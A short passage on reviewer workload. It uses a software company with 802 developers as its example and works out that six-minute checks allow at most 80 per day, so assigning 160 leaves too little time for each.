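None of this works if reviewers have too much to read, as those at the software company with 802 developers probably did. Managers can calculate a workload limit from the time a proper check takes. If it takes six minutes, one person can do at most 80 checks in an eight-hour day without a break. Assigning her 160 leaves three minutes for each, which is too little for a proper check.
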